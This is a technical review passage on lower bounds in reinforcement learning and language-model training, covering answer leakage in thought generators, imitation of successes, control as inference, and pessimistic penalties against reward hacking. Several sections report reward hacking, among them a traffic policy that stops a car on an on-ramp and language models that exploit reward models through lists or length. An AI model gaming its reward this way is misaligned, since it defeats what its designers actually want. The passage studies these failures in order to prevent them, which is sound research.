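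Tang and colleagues did beat fine-tuning on proofs, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, Tang's group trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. This suggests that the method doesn't always fail to beat fine-tuning. However, Tang and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of passes through the data, and JEPO does more computation in each pass. It also trains on each proof after several different thoughts, which might help even if the thoughts contain little useful reasoning. Removing the supervised term made the likelihood level off at a worse value.

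Length alone can't show whether a model uses its thoughts. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests this more directly by replacing a thought with one of similar length from another question. If the model ignores its thoughts, the answer's probability should hardly change, but it fell on average for every model in the paper. Those models learned from checkable answers, so the result doesn't establish how likelihood rewards affect the thoughts that remain after training. The test also can't tell whether a thought merely states the answer, since replacing such a thought would lower the probability too.

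### Showing the answer to the thought generator

The full ELBO uses a separate approximate posterior q, which is given the answer when it generates the thought. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains such a generator and uses its thoughts to train a reasoning model that receives only the question. On hard questions, which the reasoning model seldom solves, giving the generator the answer can produce many more useful examples.

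The generator can copy the answer into the thought, which makes the answer nearly certain without any reasoning. This is the opposite of the failure in which the model ignores the thought. The ELBO's KL term penalizes thoughts that the reasoning model would be unlikely to write, but the penalty may be too small to prevent the copying.

For example, suppose the reasoning model has probability 0.001 of deriving the answer to a hard question and probability 0.01 of writing a bare guess that happens to be right. Suppose also that the answer is certain after either thought. The target is log 0.011 = −4.51. A generator that always writes the derivation gives a bound of log 0.001 = −6.91, and one that always writes the lucky guess gives −4.61. If the reasoning model then learns to guess this answer more often, log p(a) rises on the training question, but the model has learned nothing that helps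 with a new one. A loose bound isn't the only cause of this problem, because even the exact posterior would choose the guess ten times out of eleven.

Zhou and colleagues noticed in pilot experiments that the generator had trouble using hints without taking such shortcuts. Maximizing the ELBO over q minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(q ‖ posterior), which averages over the generator's own thoughts, so a generator that leaks answers keeps learning from leaked answers. Zhou and colleagues switched to the forward KL divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), which averages over thoughts from the exact posterior.

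To approximate it, they have the reasoning model write thoughts without the hint and weight each thought by how often it leads to a correct answer. The generator then learns to imitate the successful thoughts. Because the reasoning model never saw the answer, it can state the answer early only by guessing. The resulting objective is an approximation, not a lower bound. If the reasoning model never solves a question, the generator has no successful thoughts to imitate for that question.

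The next stage trains the reasoning model on the generator's thoughts, using a multi-sample bound with importance weights. These weights include the ratio p(z)/q(z|a), which should be tiny for a thought that depends on seeing the answer. For long thoughts the ratio is too noisy, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with its per-token geometric mean, which penalizes such thoughts much less. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token thought are each 1,000 times as likely when the answer is visible, and the rest are unaffected, the full ratio is 10⁻³⁰ but the per-token mean is 0.93.

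With Qwen3-4B-Base, the method still averaged 55.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. Without the hint, the average fell to 48.2%. This shows that the hint helped, but it doesn't compare the two KL divergences, so the evidence that the forward version prevents leakage is weaker.

### Later tests of leakage

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured leakage in ordinary fine-tuning on generated thoughts, without a variational bound. The measure was how often a thought stated the correct answer within its first fifth. In two comparisons, 48.7% and 45.2% of thoughts generated with access to the answer did so, compared with 36.5% and 35.8% of those generated without it.

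The thoughts written with the answer in view were also shorter. Yet models trained on them wrote longer thoughts at test time and scored worse, apparently because they hadn't learned to reach an answer they didn't know. A tighter length limit increased the disadvantage. So leakage can do harm even when the thoughts look reasonable and lead to the right answers.

*Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of RAVR, a method that samples thoughts with the answer visible. The paper proposes KL terms in both directions. One trains the model that sees only the question to match the generator that sees the answer, and the other keeps the generator close to what that model can produce.

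*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents CoVRL, a method that samples thoughts for each training example either from the question alone or with the answer visible, and corrects for the choice with importance weights. When 90% of the samples came from the question alone, thoughts became shorter during training. When only 10% did, thoughts became longer and accuracy was higher, but an equal mixture worked best. Wen and colleagues attribute the shortening to the KL penalty. If the reward is hard to raise, the model can still improve its score by shortening its thoughts, which lowers the penalty. This explanation differs from that of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, and it can't account for the collapse in their main runs on long answers, which had no KL penalty.

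Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with several earlier methods on the same non-mathematical questions and tested the results on nine benchmarks. The model averaged 37.8% before training. Among the methods that generate thoughts from the question alone, JEPO averaged 46.5%, the probability reward 47.1% and the average token probability 47.9%. RAVR, which shows the thought generator the answer, averaged 47.8%, and CoVRL, which uses the mixture, averaged 50.2%. Showing the generator the answer therefore did not ruin training, but it gave no clear advantage without the mixture.

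## Lower bounds that turn reward maximization into imitation or inference

A simple alternative to reinforcement learning is to collect answers, keep the successful ones and fine-tune the model to imitate them. This maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. A related approach assumes that the agent succeeded and infers which actions it probably took. Both approaches can go wrong because a success may have been luck.

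### Why imitating successes raises a bound on reward

Suppose an old policy wrote the answers. For each answer, let R be its reward and r its probability ratio (new policy over old). Importance weighting gives

expected reward of the new policy = average of r × R over the old policy's answers

The curve log r touches the line r − 1 at r = 1 and lies below it everywhere else, so r ≥ 1 + log r. If no reward is negative, multiplying both sides by R preserves the inequality, and

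expected reward ≥ average of R + average of R log r

The first term is the old policy's expected reward, which training can't change. If every reward is 0 or 1, the second term is the old success rate times the average of log r over the successful answers. The old policy's probabilities are fixed, so maximizing the bound means maximizing the new policy's log-probability of those answers. Fine-tuning on successes does exactly this. (A negative reward would reverse the inequality, which is the sign problem that bad answers cause in diffusion language models.)

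Like TRPO's bound, this one equals the target at the old policy. The gap grows as the new policy moves away.

| Probability ratio r | Bound, 1 + log r | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.61 | 0.81 |

Making a successful answer five times as likely multiplies its contribution to the expected reward by 5, but the bound rises only to 2.61 times the original contribution. As the answer's probability approaches zero, the bound goes to minus infinity, although the real loss is at most the answer's original contribution. Training on the bound therefore leads the policy to keep some probability on every kind of success in the data, even when dropping some of them would raise the expected reward.

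*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, and the right lever gives it on every pull. The old policy pulls each equally often, so one third of the successes come from the left lever and two thirds from the right. A model that imitates the successes learns these proportions and gets an average reward of 5/6, although always pulling the right lever would get 1.

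| Probability of pulling right | Expected reward | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (old policy) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.667 (best for the bound) | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 0.9 | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.114 |

The bound peaks at two thirds because the gap grows faster than the reward beyond that point. Training still improves on the old policy, but it stops early.

### Refreshing the bound

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, connected one of Hinton's earlier learning rules to EM. They gave conditions under which the rule is guaranteed to increase the average return, even when it changes the parameters a lot. The guarantee holds because the lower bound equals the target at the starting parameters, so any update that raises the bound also raises the target. *Reward-weighted regression*, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, uses the same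 bound with rewards of different sizes, so better actions get more weight in the imitation.

Le Roux (2016), in *Efficient iterative policy optimization*, generalized the bound so that it can touch the target at any chosen policy, not only the one that collected the data. Training can then maximize the bound, move the touching point to the new policy and repeat, using importance weights instead of collecting new data. Le Roux wanted this for online advertising, where a company may log billions of displays but can release a new policy only every few hours or days. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, several rounds per batch of data worked better than one, until the importance weights became too noisy.

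Le Roux also explains the drawback of adding a constant β to all rewards to make them non-negative. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it lowers the bound by β times the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Because β must be large enough to offset the most negative reward, a single very bad outcome can slow down all learning.

With fresh data in every round, the expected reward in the lever example rises quickly, from 0.75 to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94. Each round multiplies each lever's probability by its success rate and rescales the results to sum to 1, which doubles the odds of choosing the right lever. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) proves convergence to the best policy for a version that fits the weighted data exactly in each round. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, extend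 this to a finite number of gradient steps per round, for a choice among a fixed set of actions with positive rewards.

They also prove that reusing old data can speed up learning. If the best of K actions starts with a small probability x, plain REINFORCE with fresh data at every step can get stuck near worse actions for at least about x^−(K−1) steps. Reusing each batch for about 1/x steps brings the policy close to optimal within about (1/x) log(1/x) steps. With three actions and x = 0.01, that is roughly 460 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

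In the earlier example of coverage collapse, exact gradient steps on the expected reward made the best answer rarer because a slightly worse one was more common. Fitting the reward-weighted data instead raises the best answer's probability from 17% to 27% in the first round, and by the eleventh round it is more common than the worse one. The bound heavily penalizes losing any success, which holds the policy back in the lever example but protects a rare good answer here.

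### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often uses a fixed dataset, so there are no new samples to refresh the bound. Qin and Springenberg apply Le Roux's idea to this case. They choose an auxiliary distribution q, usually a slightly older copy of the model, and weight each successful answer by

q(answer) / old policy's probability of the answer

The bound approaches the expected reward as q approaches the current model, but the weights become noisier as q moves away from the old policy, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them. Unlike clipping a policy-gradient weight, this keeps the bound valid, because any q gives a valid bound. In the lever example, their method, *iw-SFT*, learns to pull right every time.

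They describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures, using the old policy's probabilities, which show how often it tried each lever. If these probabilities are wrong, the method can favor the worse lever. Suppose the old policy pulled left 90% of the time, so that 82% of the successes came from the left lever and 18% from the right. With the correct probabilities, the weights still lead the model to the right lever. If the program instead uses equal probabilities for the two levers, each round increases the weight on the left lever until the model always pulls it and earns 0.5, less than the old policy's 0.55.

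This matters for their language-model experiment, in which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning texts. Another model had written the texts, and its probabilities were unavailable, so they used the starting model's probabilities. The weights therefore depend on how much more likely an answer has become during training, not on how often the model that wrote the texts failed. The table compares the results with ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting model. *Forced thinking* means inserting the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop reasoning.

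| Accuracy in % | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with forced thinking | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per answer | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The 10-point gain on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. On the page for their released model, Qin and Springenberg report that iw-SFT scored 53.3% on the first half of AIME 2025, one problem fewer than ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 60.0%. These results are weak evidence that the tighter bound improves mathematical reasoning.

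The robot experiments are better suited to the theory, because Qin and Springenberg could estimate the old policy by training a model on all of its data. They also had quality ratings for each attempt and sampled better attempts more often. On mixed-quality data for a simulated walking robot, ordinary fine-tuning on the best attempts scored 58.8, adding the quality ratings gave 66.2, and adding importance weights gave 75.8. On a hopping robot, the three scores were 79.0, 84.9 and 85.0, so the weights added almost nothing. The weights also made no clear difference on expert data, which had few failures to learn from.

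*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes a different weighting, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), which multiplies each example's gradient by the model's current probability p of that example. Since p × ∇log p = ∇p, DFT follows the gradient of the probability instead of its logarithm, so the model learns little from examples to which it assigns low probability.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) proves that DFT also corresponds to a tighter bound on expected reward, but finds that it can make training unstable. With 10,000 training examples, DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 11 points on mathematics. On medical questions it reached only 29.2%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.4% before any training. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on examples to which it already assigns high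 probability and drifts away from its starting point. Adding a small KL penalty toward the starting model raised the medical score to 42.0%. The same penalty added to ordinary fine-tuning gave only 31.0%, so the improvement came from combining the penalty with DFT. With 100,000 examples, DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning on the medical questions even without the penalty.

### Inference that assumes good luck

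*Control as inference* also starts from success, but treats choosing actions as finding a posterior. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds to each step an imaginary observation that the step was optimal, with probability e^reward. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all rewards keeps this probability at or below 1 without changing any preference. The policy is then the posterior distribution over actions, given that every step was optimal.

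Inference works well for maximizing reward when actions have predictable results. Exact inference then gives the policy that maximizes expected reward plus policy entropy, and scaling up the rewards reduces the influence of the entropy term. When results are random, exact inference instead ranks an action by the log of its average exponentiated reward, which rare large rewards dominate.

For example, suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while a safe action always pays 5. The log of the average exponentiated reward is log(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9) = 7.70 for the gamble and 5 for the safe action. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, the posterior puts 94% on the gamble, and a policy that samples actions from this posterior earns only 1.25 on average.

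The mistake is that conditioning on success changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as of actions. Given success, the gamble paid off with probability 99.96%, but an agent that takes it wins only 10% of the time. Levine describes this as assuming some control over the environment's *dynamics*, the rules that determine what follows an action.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve the problem. In this example, exact inference favors the safe action most when both rewards are divided by 4.55, and even then the policy takes the gamble 37.5% of the time. Smaller rewards make the policy more random, and larger ones make it more optimistic.

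Levine's solution is to use an approximate posterior that can change the actions but must keep the true dynamics. In the ELBO, the probabilities of the outcomes then appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, which leaves

log-probability of success ≥ average of (total reward − log q(actions)) + constant

The average is over the outcomes the policy would actually produce, so the bound contains the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. The table omits the entropy, which is zero once the action is fixed.

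| | Expected reward | Exact inference | Bound with true dynamics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1 | 7.70 | 1 | 6.70 |
| Safe action | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With the true dynamics, the policy takes the gamble only 1.8% of the time and earns 4.93. The bound is looser, since its highest value for the whole problem is 4.33, while the exact log-probability of success is 7.07. Training cannot close this gap, but closing it would restore the preference for the gamble.

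The reason is that the real target is the expected reward, not the inference quantity. The inference quantity is the log of the average exponentiated reward, which by Jensen's inequality is an upper bound on the expected reward, so raising it doesn't guarantee that the expected reward rises. The gap in Levine's ELBO happens to remove exactly the part of the inference quantity that comes from luck.

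### Policies that ask for a high return

*Return-conditioned* policies can make the same mistake in practice. A model such as the Decision Transformer learns from recorded attempts to predict the next action, given the current state and the total reward that followed. To use it, one gives it a high return as input and takes the actions it predicts.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the problem in a small gambling task, with data from a random policy that tried each of three actions equally often. One action always returns 1. The other two are gambles, one of which returns 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. Of the recorded attempts that returned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A model conditioned on a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns −0.17 on average, however much data it is trained on.

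The proportions are the same as in the lever example, and training again succeeds in one sense. It raises the probability of passing the filter, which is the quantity that the bound for filtered imitation applies to. The policy obtains a return of 1 in five out of six attempts, up from half in the original data. But the remaining sixth of attempts lose 6 on average, and the filter had removed all such losses from the data the policy was trained on.

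Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on that goal leaves the dynamics unchanged. Their remedy, ESPER, first groups the recorded attempts, using a training loss that rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes groups that help predict the environment's random results. It then computes each group's average return and trains the policy on these averages instead of the individual returns. In the gambling task, each group could contain the attempts that took the same action, so ESPER would label a lucky win at the bad gamble −2.5 instead of 1.

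They compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action instead of imitating successful attempts. The highest possible average score on each task is 1. The second task is a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game with randomly placed tiles.

| Best average score | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
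| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the Decision Transformer on 2048, while ESPER came closer to its target returns. ESPER also scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes plays randomly. The paper gives conflicting scores for the Decision Transformer, 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table, both lower than ESPER's. However, ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

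Earlier tests mostly didn't reveal the problem because popular benchmarks, such as simulated robots and Atari games, are nearly deterministic. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that return-conditioned training finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including nearly deterministic dynamics and data that cover expert behaviour. A language model that only writes text meets the first condition, since each token it chooses becomes part of the text. A conversation doesn't meet it, because the user's replies are partly unpredictable. A dialogue may therefore have ended well because of what the user said.

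## Pessimistic bounds as a guard against reward hacking

The return-conditioned policies failed because lucky results made a bad gamble look good. A reward can be misleading even without luck, because designers often have only a *proxy* for the *true* reward, the one they want. *Reward hacking* means that training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary driving, journeys tend to be shorter when the average speed is higher. But a policy trained on average speed learned to stop a car on a highway on-ramp indefinitely. Cars on the highway then sped past, while the cars behind the stopped one never arrived.

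A proxy can overstate the true reward by any amount, so a high score does not guarantee any minimum true reward. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from the score to try to make it a lower bound on the true reward.

### Why optimization finds overestimates

Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and its estimates of those values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 too high on average. With 100 actions, it will be 2.51 too high. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore favors errors that overstate value, and the effect grows with the number of actions.

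In reinforcement learning these errors can also accumulate. Many methods train a *critic*, a network that estimates the return from taking an action and then following the policy. Its training target is the reward at this step plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next step. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) explains that this passes overestimates from later steps to earlier ones. With a discount of 0.99, an extra error of 0.1 at every step adds up to about 10.

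Underestimates do less harm, because the policy avoids the actions they affect. A lower bound makes use of this difference. Write L for a policy's true value, B for the bound and G for the gap. If training finds the policy π* with the highest bound, then for any other policy π

L(π*) ≥ B(π*) ≥ B(π) = L(π) − G(π)

The chosen policy is therefore worse than the best policy by at most the gap at the best policy. Large gaps at bad policies don't weaken this guarantee. The designer wants a gap that is large where the estimates are unreliable and small for good policies. PPO's clipping is also pessimistic, but only relative to its unclipped surrogate.

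### Taking the lower of two estimates

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the training target. In the ten-action example, if the first critic chooses the action and the second critic's errors are independent of the first's, the lower estimate is on average only 0.05 too low, whereas the first critic's estimate alone is 1.54 too high. If both critics make the same errors, taking the minimum doesn't reduce the overestimate. Real critics' errors are partly correlated, because the critics learn from the same data and the same targets.

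The minimum is 0.56 too low on average for an action chosen without looking at the estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this underestimation as far preferable to overestimation. The minimum is also lower where the estimates are noisier, which steers the policy toward states where the critics' estimates are reliable.

They tested the effect on simulated robots by removing only the minimum from the method. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

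| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

The minimum made a large difference on three tasks and almost none on the fourth. But it is a heuristic, not a proven lower bound, and these agents could correct their mistakes by trying an overrated action and seeing the result.

### Conservative Q-learning

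*Offline* reinforcement learning works from a fixed dataset, so the agent never finds out that it has overrated an action. For this setting, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's training loss:

α × (average estimate for the policy's actions − average estimate for the data's actions)

Minimizing this lowers the estimates for actions that the policy prefers and raises them for actions that are common in the data. In a problem with a single step and exact rewards, conservative Q-learning (CQL) gives

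estimate = true value − α × (policy's probability of the action / data's probability of it − 1)

For example, suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and the policy does the reverse. With α = 0.1, the estimate for B is 0.80 too low and the estimate for A is 0.09 too high. So CQL can overestimate the value of a single action, but its average estimate over the policy's choices is 0.71 too low.

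That average shortfall is α times the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) between the policy and the data. This divergence is the probability ratio minus 1, averaged over the policy's actions, and it is zero when the two distributions match.

If the critic's updates are exact, any positive α gives a lower bound on the policy's value. With limited data, α must also be large enough to cover the sampling error. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it is enough in every state for α to exceed

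constant / (√(number of visits to the state) × χ² in that state)

The constant depends on the rewards, the discount and the randomness of the environment. With more data, α can be smaller, but it must be larger when the policy is very close to the data, because the penalty then almost vanishes while the sampling error remains. The theorem also assumes that the data include every action the policy might take, and a policy that is still being trained must change slowly. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

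Kumar and colleagues checked the bound in practice by comparing predicted values with actual returns on three datasets for a hopping robot. They reported the predicted value minus the actual return, so positive numbers are overestimates.

| Data | CQL | Lower of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-quality | −7 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | +15 million | +2,470 |
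| Medium-quality and expert | −43 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |

CQL's value estimates were slightly too low each time. Even the lowest estimate from 20 critics was far too high, presumably because all of the critics made similar errors about actions missing from the data.

CQL's advantage in actual performance was largest on data that mixed very different policies. On a mix of random and expert data for a walking robot, it scored 91.1, compared with 2.7 for the best earlier method, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On medium-quality data from a single policy, it scored 79.2, slightly below the best earlier method's 81.3. On the Atari game Q*bert, with 1% of the recorded data, it scored 14,012, while the best alternative scored 384.

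Pessimism can also keep a policy too close to poor data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL did worse as the share of random data grew. This may be because CQL's penalty rises with the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data, which can grow as expert data become scarcer even if the expert is just as good. If a policy copies only the expert's actions and the random data never contain them, the divergence is 1 when half the data come from the expert, 9 when a tenth do and 99 when a hundredth do. Having fewer expert examples may also explain part of the decline.

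### A lower bound from a correlated proxy

CQL assumes that the recorded rewards are correct. Laidlaw and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty to handle incorrect rewards. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They require the proxy reward to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the proxy can be wrong by any amount. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

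Let T be a new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and P its gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The theorem is

T ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² compares the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The theorem also assumes that the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy does.

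The proof uses the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized true reward. This difference has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies changes the average of a quantity with variance v by at most √(vχ²). The average of this difference changes by P − rT, so P − rT ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²). Solving for T gives the theorem.

The same inequality shows that P can't exceed √χ². The bound is therefore positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the base policy. That fraction is 60% for r = 0.8 and 87% for r = 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which no policy reaches this fraction, even though some policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward.

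Smaller steps don't help, because the square root makes this penalty shrink only in proportion to the step, as the gain does. By contrast, TRPO's penalty shrinks with the square of a small step, so it eventually becomes smaller than the gain. If no policy has a positive bound, the best choice is to stay at the base policy, which at least avoids reward hacking.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead optimize for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same units, this gives

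T ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

For r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and P = 0.8, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.28, compared with 0.25 from the original. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, P > √((1 − r²)χ²), so the tighter one doesn't certify any additional policy as an improvement, though it can change which policy scores best. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the original method, as expected from training for the worst case. More usefully, they report higher and steadier average rewards over a large range of correlations.

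### Chi-squared and KL penalties in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, use it to estimate the divergence, and subtract the penalty from the proxy reward. They compare this penalty with the usual one in language-model training, a KL divergence between the policies' action probabilities. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

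| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every task showed reward hacking. The penalized results are somewhat optimistic, because the table uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward for each method. A designer who needs a proxy can't choose the weight this way, because they can't measure the true reward.

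On insulin dosing, most of the improvement came from comparing occupancy measures rather than from using chi-squared divergence. A KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. The proxy rewards saving money on insulin, so a policy can increase its proxy reward by giving slightly less at each step. This hardly changes its action probabilities, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

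For a language model that answers a single prompt, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, so comparing KL with chi-squared in this setting isolates the choice of divergence. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely as before contributes log 1,000 = 6.9 to the average that defines the KL divergence, but 999 to the average that defines chi-squared. The median rewards were close, but one of the five KL runs hacked the reward. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred that run's answers to the base model's only 11.9% of the time, while the lowest figure with chi-squared was 52.0%.

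The weight of the penalty mattered more than its type.

| Penalty weight | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

The model hacked the reward when the penalty was weak, and its "true" reward ended up slightly below the base model's 16.37 when the penalty was strong. The chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of weights. The "true" rewards came from a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that this model could also be hacked with enough training.

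The insulin results also show that the guarantee can fail in practice. According to the theorem, the largest weight tested should prevent reward hacking at any positive correlation. Yet with that weight on the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the median true reward was −113.3, far below the base policy's −72.6. The likely cause is error in the estimated divergence or in the optimization, since the theorem assumes the exact divergence and a policy that maximizes the bound.

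### Reward models that share an error

Language-model training often uses a *reward model*, a network that learns from human preferences to score answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied whether an ensemble of reward models prevents reward hacking. They pretrained five copies of a model from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times.

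The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about answers that one of them had selected. When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models that shared its pretraining scored the same summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. Part of the selecting model's high score was therefore its own error, which models with the same pretraining partly shared.

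Averaging the scores of five reward models helped. A larger reward model scored the chosen summaries higher than the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90.0% with five that didn't. Using the lowest of the five scores instead of the average gave 88.3%, so the more pessimistic rule was slightly worse here.

Reinforcement learning moves the model further from its starting point than choosing among 64 answers does, and the ensemble reduced reward hacking there but did not stop it. On a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The score given by the larger reward model fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 when it used the average of five separately pretrained ones.

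The ensemble failed where all its members made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue preference data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries became twice as long, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement can't correct an error that every member makes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, which is where training moves the language model's answers.

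### Work on language models in 2025 and 2026

Pretraining several models is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share most of one network, add small trainable modules to it, or average the weights of several reward models. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a drawback, because models that share more of their training also share more of their errors.

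*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty into a single reward model. The model computes each score from a small number of hidden factors, which is meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant features such as length. Duan, Rong and colleagues report that this substantially reduces reward hacking. The model estimates these factors by variational inference, so its measure of uncertainty depends on an approximate posterior, which may be wrong.

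*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a different penalty. It acknowledges that a KL penalty on each token significantly reduces reward hacking, but argues that it restricts the model too much and can make the final results worse. The paper instead penalizes changes in the overall distribution of answers, as measured in the reward model's internal representation, which leaves individual answers more freedom.

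*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. Reward models are most reliable on typical answers, so the method subtracts a penalty from each answer's score that is larger for unusual answers. If the penalty always exceeds the reward model's overestimate, the result is a lower bound on the true reward. But an excellent answer may get a large penalty because it is unusual, and an answer formatted as a list may get a small one, even if the reward model overrates it, if lists are common in the preference data.
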